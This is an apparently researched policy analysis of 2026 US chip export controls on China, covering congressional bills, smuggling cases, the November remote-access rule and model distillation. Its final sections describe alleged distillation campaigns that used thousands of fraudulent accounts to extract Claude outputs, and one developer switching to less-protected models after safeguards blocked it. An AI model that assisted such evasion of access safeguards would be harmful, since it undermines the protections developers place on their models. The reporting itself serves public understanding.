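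WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks got the bill into the Senate version of the annual defence bill in July. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described Banks's measure as one of three on exports to China that lawmakers were adding, and Beijing objected to them all. So when Amodei published his post later that month, he was arguing against the administration's policy but had considerable support in Congress.

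By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions' provisions on Asia. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export bills to the final text. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not held the final vote by 5 December.

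The December version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes that it will refuse such sales because Blackwell exceeds the limits in the January rule, so the ban would mainly stop Trump from allowing them as he allowed sales of the H200. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200.

### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Nvidia's case for selling to China starts with software. AI developers write their programs for particular chips, and most use Nvidia's chips and programming tools. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that code, so companies that can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to switch.

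If the United States cuts Chinese developers off from Nvidia's chips, they have to switch to Huawei's. Huawei then gains revenue to spend on better chips, and thousands of engineers finding faults in its software. In time it might compete with Nvidia in other countries too. eWeek summarised Nvidia's view that limits on sales could create long-term competitors and reduce American influence. Technopolis News quoted Huang as saying in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Kessler's remark about strengthening American technology reflects much the same idea.

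Some of this is plausible. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips is the kind of problem engineers solve with practice. Chinese companies also still want Nvidia's chips. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that meets the export limits, worth more than $35 billion at list price. That is over fourteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in China in its latest quarter.

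China's effort to make its own chips began before the 2022 export controls. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. At the time, most Chinese companies could freely buy American chips. The controls may well have intensified the effort. The state put more money into the fund's third round, in 2024, than into either of the earlier rounds.

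Sales would also do little to hold Huawei back while it can sell everything it makes. Memory and manufacturing equipment limit its output more than demand does, so another 100,000 Nvidia chips would probably add to China's total compute without replacing many Huawei chips. Huawei might lose some pricing power and some attention from engineers, and those losses would matter more once its factories could meet demand.

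Policymakers who want to keep China dependent on American chips will therefore find it hard to set a sales volume that does so without giving up too much of the American lead in compute. A few tens of thousands of H200s would leave most of the Chinese market to Huawei. Millions might hold the market for Nvidia, but they would also erase much of that lead.

How to weigh this depends largely on when extremely powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within a year or two, as Amodei expects, chips delivered in 2026 matter far more than Huawei's strength in 2032. Someone who expects progress to take fifteen years has more reason to worry about Huawei, because China would have time to build the missing parts of its industry while the controls were in place. Huang's argument is about that longer period, so evidence from 2026 cannot refute it.

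#### How much of the market Chinese chips have

In August James reported that Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the Chinese market and that Nvidia's H200 had arrived too late. That is consistent with Nvidia being able to sell few of its better chips there that year, but new sales don't reliably show which chips Chinese companies are using. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips supply only about half of the compute located in China, even without counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If Nvidia delivers the three million RTX cards, its share of new sales will rise again.

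Huawei's share of the market depends as much on what Beijing and Washington permit as on how good its chips are. A Chinese company that buys Huawei chips because it can't import an H200 may still want the H200.

### What Beijing's refusal shows

The strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips works only if China is willing to buy them. Beijing instead limited imports of a better chip to protect the market for worse Chinese ones. Washington could not have taken Huawei's customers simply by allowing sales, because the Chinese government was reserving customers for Huawei. Sacks himself came close to conceding this in January.

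Huang's supporters can answer that Beijing behaves this way because of American policy. The United States allowed the H20, blocked it, then allowed it again within about two years. That gave Beijing good reason to avoid relying on the next American chip, even one that Chinese companies want. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have kept buying Nvidia chips, and Beijing might have tolerated it. This is a serious criticism of the decisions made since 2022, but a weaker argument for selling now, because a few approved shipments won't restore Beijing's trust.

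The refusal also complicates Amodei's argument. Beijing left 600,000 American chips where companies could not use them. If compute were as decisive as he thinks, one might expect Beijing to take every chip it could get. Its officials may believe China can stay close to the frontier with the compute it has. They may also think a strong chip industry later is worth slower progress now, or expect Chinese companies to get enough chips by smuggling and renting.

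Beijing's rationing of the chips fits Amodei's view better. It was more willing to allow H200s for training than for inference, which suggests that officials also thought American chips were hardest to replace in training. The rise in server prices shows that the shortage affected Chinese companies too, although Beijing's import limits contributed to it.

For most of 2026, Chinese policy kept H200s out of the mainland about as effectively as an American ban would have. This may not last. Beijing let in some chips in August and could release the Hong Kong stock whenever it decides it needs compute more urgently. China would then gain several hundred thousand chips at once, perhaps when they mattered most to it, and the United States could no longer prevent this by refusing licences.

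### Equipment controls and the MATCH Act

Controls on chipmaking equipment avoid part of the self-sufficiency problem. A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China creates demand for Huawei's, but Huawei can meet that demand only if its manufacturer, SMIC, has the machines to produce more. If equipment controls keep SMIC's output low, Chinese companies cannot easily replace the banned chips. Selling China the equipment but not the chips would be the worst combination for Amodei's purposes.

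ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most important of these machines. The Netherlands has never let it sell China its most advanced kind, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC uses an older kind that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and prints the finest layers in several passes. This is slower and wastes more chips, but it works well enough to produce Huawei's processors. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of the better DUV machines since 2023, though their rules are less strict than the United States would like. The machines already in China still need spare parts and servicing.

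The MATCH Act is meant to close those gaps, and lawmakers want to pass it in the same defence bill. It would press allies to match American controls within 150 days, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news report of 5 December. If they did not, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' equipment. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) that these controls could cover ASML's immersion DUV machines, as well as parts and maintenance for machines already delivered.

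The act's restrictions on servicing would probably have the quickest effect. A ban on parts and repairs could gradually reduce what SMIC's existing factories produce, whereas a ban on new machines limits how fast the company can expand. Anthropic had already asked the Senate for controls on servicing. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort to pass the bill, argues that keeping the equipment out is necessary to stop China from building its own advanced chip industry.

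The cost would fall mainly on allies. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, and 葉 cited a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent. The Japanese suppliers Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same demands.

European governments have objected strongly to the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute. The Dutch foreign minister said the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, and the EU's trade commissioner wanted allies to agree on such controls. When European officials complained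 to the White House, it told them the bill was Congress's initiative.

These objections matter because the controls depend on allied cooperation. American companies make many of the parts and tools that chip factories need, so Washington has some power to compel ASML. But Dutch and Japanese officials have to inspect exports, investigate suspicious buyers and decide which new machines to restrict. They will probably do this less willingly if the United States has forced the policy on them.

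ASML says a blockade of its machines would speed up the development of Chinese equipment and defeat its own purpose, 快科技 reported, which is nearly the same argument Nvidia makes about chips. A blockade probably would give Chinese toolmakers more incentive, but it is less clear that they could act on it soon. Huawei already makes chips that Chinese companies can use instead of the H200, at least for running models, while Chinese manufacturers have much further to go in lithography. Epoch AI expected SMIC to stay behind until 2030. Even if a Chinese company built a good machine tomorrow, it would need years to produce it in quantity and install it in factories.

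The same delays apply to the controls. SMIC can keep using the machines and parts it has already bought, so tighter equipment rules in 2027 might barely change how many chips China makes until 2028 or later. On Amodei's timetable, that could be too late to affect the models he fears most. A decision about H200 sales would have a much quicker effect.

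## Smuggled chips, rented compute and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can use American chips without an American licence by smuggling them into China or renting them abroad. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips made up just over half of China's compute in 2026. In July, Amodei asked the government to crack down on "rampant smuggling" and on workarounds. This part of his request concerned more chips than BIS had licensed for China. Smuggling was already a crime, but renting was lawful until a new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

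### How the two routes work

Smuggling often starts with an ordinary sale. A company in a country such as Malaysia orders servers containing Nvidia chips, tells the seller it will use them there, and then sends them on to China, sometimes through several other companies and with false papers. Nvidia sells most of its chips through server makers and distributors, so it may not know where they end up.

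A Chinese developer that rents chips signs a contract with a data centre abroad, uploads its training data and runs the training over the internet. It then downloads the weights. David Feith, a former White House official, told the Senate in June that the chip stays outside China while most of the strategic benefit goes to China (Feith).

Renting was lawful because US export law covers goods, software and technology sent abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces the gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion, repeated in 2014, that a company providing computing capacity through the cloud is not exporting anything. A data centre in Malaysia that had lawfully bought Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them to a company in Beijing that was barred from buying them. The Biden administration issued a limit on remote access in its last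 days, but the Trump administration dropped it and had no replacement for more than a year.

Some Chinese companies also seem to have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS had required a licence for such sales since November 2023. In January 2025 it made the requirement part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule. Sellers could then argue that the older requirement no longer applied either. Feith said that Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere could buy servers full of Blackwell chips, which Trump had repeatedly said Chinese buyers should not have.

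BIS answered on Sunday 31 May 2026, in what Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight called a rare weekend release. It said exporters need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), the 2023 requirement had been in force all along. If so, the subsidiaries' suppliers broke the law, though prosecutors might struggle to convict anyone over a requirement that BIS took a year to clarify.

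### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was about 660,000, which Feith described as roughly a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 falls within Epoch AI's range.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher number. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents would probably be larger.

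Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. The servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this gap could exist without smuggling. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

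Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary ones, and the analysts valued this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. This is good evidence that AI servers reach China this way, but it accounts for far less than 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, and some of those could be weaker models that US rules allow. For the rest, outsiders have to trust the firm's private data, which it sells to subscribers.

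#### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder and director of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They allege a $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Feith said it would be the largest export-control case in American history. Reuters separately reported that Super Micro's buyers included two Chinese universities with military links, both on the Entity List.

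At $300,000 to $400,000 per server, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips, so the largest case on record would account for at most a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Either the estimate is much too high or the authorities have caught only a small part of the trade.

#### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. American officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, helped broker $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia. According to a headline in The Information, the resulting chip sales to China came to more than $7 billion.

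A rental business is good cover for smuggling because it has a legitimate reason to order thousands of chips and to have Chinese customers. Investigators therefore have to check whether the servers are still there. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company's sites with the Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal inquiry. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia.

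Neither government had announced charges by 16 November, when the Commerce and Justice departments described the inquiry. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, although on 4 December Nanos and colleagues described him as "back in the chair".

It had also divided the administration. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is right, the government delayed mainly to protect its truce with Beijing, not because it lacked investigators or evidence.

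### The chips behind DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen

A model's published weights don't reveal which chips produced them, so outsiders depend on what developers disclose and on leaks.

DeepSeek said it trained V3, its December 2024 model, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei judged that DeepSeek's wider stock consisted of chips that were still legal, chips that had arrived before they were banned, and some that had very probably been smuggled. In May 2026, Anthropic cited reports that DeepSeek had since used banned chips. If true, this would have breached the controls, but the reports are weaker evidence than a technical paper or a court case.

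Moonshot named the H800 in its technical report on Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of K3. It is less clear which hardware Moonshot used for K3. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2, so Moonshot may well have needed more chips or newer ones. It could have rented them without breaking any American rule at the time.

The same distinction matters for the South-East Asian data centres where Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, and ByteDance reportedly train their models. If they rented the chips there from foreign owners, they were using a gap in the law that a new rule could close but better policing could not.

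### The bills before Congress

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS control remote access to a chip the same way it controls the chip's sale. Lawler told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions. The Senate had not passed the bill by early December, although Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation they expected next.

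The Chip Security Act would target smuggling by requiring makers of advanced chips to build in technical means of detecting diversion. One method is to have the chip answer signals from a computer at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. A chip that should be in Malaysia but always answers too slowly has probably moved. Investigators could then check thousands of chips without visiting them, which they can't do now. In mid-November the proposal was still one of several chip bills before the Senate. Even if Congress passes it soon, the requirement would help more with future chips than with those already abroad.

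### The rule of 19 November

BIS released an interim final rule on 16 November without waiting for either bill. Such a rule takes effect before the public has commented, and this one came into force three days later. The stated aim of the 132-page rule is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions.

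A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In the export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. Facilities that are networked to work as one count together towards the limit. The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought the chips.

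Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the rule describes them as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.

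The rule tightens the checks that chip foundries and packaging companies must make on certain chip designers. Feith had warned in June that Chinese firms might be able to order advanced chips directly from TSMC or Samsung.

**The AI Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally repealed most of it, including the export class for model weights.

The repeal changes little for open-weight models because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had left them out of that class. The order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June also suggests that the government can restrict a closed model without relying on that class.

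The data-centre provision gets around BIS's own 2009 opinion by controlling the sale of the chip and making the licence depend on who will use it afterwards. BIS still doesn't treat renting as an export. For future sales, this works about as well as a direct control. For chips already in Malaysia, BIS relies mostly on the threat of cutting off new chips to operators that ignore the deadline. Operators that hope to buy Nvidia's next generation will take that threat seriously, but it may not deter an operator that plans to run its present chips until they wear out.

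#### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the limit of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight. The newer B300 has nearly four times the TPP, so the limit is around 200 chips.

Under the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, a single buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a licence. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the administration saw no significant risk in so little compute. Chinese companies could not use this exception, so unsurprisingly the new limit for them is less than half as high.

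The table compares the limit with some larger groups of chips. The H800 and H100 have about the same processing power as the H200.

| Group of chips | Number | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's limit, in H200s | 760 | 1 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 | 2.7 |
| All chips Chinese developers keep for training (ChinaTalk) | 128,000 | about 170 |
| xAI's Colossus data centre in late 2025 | 275,000 | about 360 |

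A training run that took Colossus 100 days would take 760 H200s almost a century. So a Chinese company that stays under the limit can't train a frontier model at one data centre, though it could train a good smaller model. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 chips could supply in five months.

The limit also loosens each year in one sense. If methods improve by a factor of three or four annually, the same 760 chips will train a much better model in 2028 than in 2026. The best models will have improved too, so this hardly affects Amodei's first concern, an authoritarian lead. It matters more for misuse, because a model can become good enough to help with a serious attack while still far behind the best.

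It is easier to stay under the limit when running models than when training them. At 64 chips per copy of K3, a data centre could run 11 copies for Chinese customers without a licence, and a company could rent that much from each of many unconnected data centres. According to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training their models at home and running them overseas.

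### The first weeks

Companies went further than the rule required. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to keep most of their business non-Chinese. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described this policy on 9 November as a 51 percent quota. After the rule came out, some sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. The rule would let those cloud companies rent several hundred chips to Chinese customers.

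Thousands of B300s, many intended for data centres with Chinese customers, came up for resale, and Asian operators began looking for American tenants. Nanos and colleagues wrote that Dell and Super Micro had reportedly stopped shipping servers that South-East Asian customers had already ordered, and that banks had suspended loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis puts the total cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion.

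Prices moved as one would expect if the controls were working, with chips scarce for Chinese buyers and slightly oversupplied for everyone else. Even before the rule, the black-market price of a B300 rack had jumped to $2.8 million, while the cost of renting a B300 fell by about 7 percent in the month to 26 November. But the fall in rental prices was small and covers only one month.

The high black-market price also suggests that companies that can no longer rent chips will have a stronger reason to buy from smugglers, who can now charge more. If the government ends lawful rentals but polices smuggling no better than before, some of the demand will move to the black market.

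### Objections to the rule

The exemption for American buyers is awkward for the five countries. Microsoft can fill a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips if the exporter files reports, but a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. Both face the same limit on Chinese customers, so only the risk of smuggling can explain the difference. American companies may well be less likely to divert chips, although prosecutors brought the largest smuggling case so far against an executive of an American company. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore has helped to investigate Megaspeed. Their governments could reasonably ask what they would gain from further cooperation. The rule instead raises the possibility of import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

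Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and the government's capacity to enforce the rule. Enforcement looks like the most serious problem. BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their own customers, including any "direct or indirect ownership or control" from the listed countries. A customer that wants to hide a Chinese owner can set up a company in Singapore with local directors. The exemption for recommendation systems is also hard to enforce, because the chips that rank videos for ByteDance can also train a language model. Operators would have to know what a customer is running, and many promise not to monitor their customers' workloads.

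BIS's recent record is not encouraging either. Feith said in June that it was on course to add fewer names to the Entity List in 2026 than in any year for a decade. It also suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would automatically extend the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, after Beijing threatened retaliation. A week before the remote-access rule came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The new rule partly makes up for this because it takes into account where a customer's ultimate parent is based, but it does not address purchases of other controlled goods by listed companies' affiliates.

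The law firm Morrison Foerster raised a different objection, calling some of the rule's statements about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". BIS had told companies since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, and operators who relied on that advice will resist any suggestion that they broke the law. They can also comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the way BIS adds up linked data centres is an obvious thing to challenge.

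The rule's authorship is also odd. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's term for AI, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This doesn't obviously weaken the rule in law, but the officials who must interpret and enforce it have publicly distanced themselves from it, at a time when their department and the Treasury were blaming each other over Megaspeed.

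China has threatened countermeasures. Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. Beijing has some reason to think a threat can get an American control suspended, as happened with the Affiliates Rule.

### What Amodei asked for and what the rule does

Anthropic had already asked for controls on remote access in Tarun Chhabra's Senate testimony of December 2025. There is little sign that the company brought about the rule. Lawler's bill predated the testimony, and the press release doesn't mention Anthropic. By late summer the government was preparing a remote-access rule that it might show to industry as early as September, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The Megaspeed affair seems to have sped up the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department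 Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

The rule gives Amodei most of what he wanted on rented compute but much less on smuggling. It leaves licensed H200 sales unchanged.

| How a Chinese company gets American compute | Before 19 November | Since 19 November |
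|---|---|---|
| Smuggling chips into China | Illegal | Still illegal, with new licence checks on sales to five countries |
| Buying chips through a subsidiary abroad | Needed a licence, according to BIS | Needs a licence |
| Renting more than about 760 H200s at a data centre abroad | Lawful | The data centre's suppliers need a licence |
| Renting fewer | Lawful | Lawful |
| Using a data centre in the United States | Lawful | Lawful |

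Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China (last row). The chips never leave the country, so export rules don't apply to them. The US government could at least watch such a site closely, and could probably shut it down faster than one in Malaysia. But to control remote access, BIS would probably need the power that the Remote Access Security Act would give it.

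## Distillation as a way around chip controls

A Chinese developer that can't buy, smuggle or rent enough chips can still learn from a model an American company trained on its own chips. Each answer from Claude or GPT takes little compute to produce, but it draws on training that took a huge amount. Distillation is therefore a partial way around the chip controls. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that the export rules did not cover it.

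### How a model's answers become training data

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only the finished text, so an outsider's model has to learn by predicting that text, as it would any other document. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this works with any model that customers can reach online, but the student loses the information in the teacher's probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says "synthetic data" would be a better name for what developers now do.

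The teacher model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student model how to reach similar answers. The teacher can also grade the student's work or write new exercises for it.

Copying a model's solutions costs less than discovering them because most of the money spent on discovery goes to failed attempts. If a model solves a hard programming task once in 200 attempts, its developer pays for all 200 to get one good solution to train on. Once the model is finished, a competitor can ask it for the solution and pay for only one answer.

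The competitor still needs a capable language model of its own to train on those answers. Distillation mainly shortens the later stages of training, and the competitor has to pay for the basic training on text first.

### How much a student learns

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems it answered correctly.

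| Extra training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The worked solutions made a very large difference on the easy problems. On the hard ones, they added at most five percentage points over training on final answers alone. The student model had only about a thousandth of Kimi K3's parameters, so a large model might gain much more.

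Distillation can work very well on narrow tasks. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) closed 75 to 95 percent of the gap between weaker and stronger models on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles, without retraining the weaker model. They compared the two models' attempts and wrote the lessons into a document for the weaker model to use.

The student's size seems to limit how much it can gain from distillation. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that called a small model many times to solve one problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters performed worse than this teacher however the researchers changed its training, but one with 4 billion parameters outperformed it. A stronger teacher doesn't always help. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026)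 cites experiments in which making the teacher larger, or training it longer, eventually stopped helping the student and sometimes made the student worse.

### Whether a distiller can overtake its teacher

Amodei claims that distillation can bring China within months of the American frontier, but not level with it. He had some support in the White House, where Michael Kratsios wrote in April that models distilled in secret "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026).

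The experiment with the larger student shows that a student can sometimes outperform its teacher. A developer could do this by using a larger model, combining several teachers, or continuing to train the student after it has learned what it can from the teacher. Each method requires the developer to have its own compute, which chip controls are meant to limit.

Kimi K3 may be an example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot was collecting answers, mostly from Anthropic's Opus models, in the months around K3's launch. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's published tests but trailed the stronger Fable 5. If the allegation is true, K3 surpassed one of the models it was trained to imitate but still did not reach the frontier.

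Overtaking the frontier is harder because a distiller has to wait for each new model to become available. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax still had to train on the answers, while Anthropic could already be working on the next model. Distillation also requires access to the model, and Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

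Amodei's claim therefore looks right if a developer relies on distillation alone. A Chinese developer could still take the lead by combining distillation with enough compute or a better method of its own.

It is much less clear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Chinese models trail by about three months, while their developers' access to compute implies a lag of eight or nine. If distillation accounted for the whole difference, its effect would be about the same as tripling or quadrupling their compute, by the same simple model. That is an upper limit, because distillation is probably not the only cause.

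In September, three American security agencies went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. The public evidence doesn't establish that. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours strong action, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular developer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) found the same in October.

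### The accusations and the replies

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Google also published a report on distillation attacks early in the year. On 23 February, Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

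On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two senators, alleging that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic made accusations against seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table lists the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges.

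| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
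| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The seventh company is SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of buying conversations with Claude from data vendors and training on them.

These numbers don't directly measure the amount of training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of those replies for training. Exchanges also vary in length, from a single line to a long piece of programming.

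Anthropic's September report does not support the White House's July claim that Moonshot copied Fable. The only attempt to copy Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its staff considered less protected.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. The American agencies' advisory of 8 September lends them some support. According to MeriTalk, the advisory covers the distilling of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. All but one of the six companies it names, StepFun, are also on Anthropic's list. In November, Reuters provided more independent evidence from a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. Deccan Chronicle's *China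 Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) carried Reuters' finding that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. This supports the claim that the practice is widespread, but not the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to each company.

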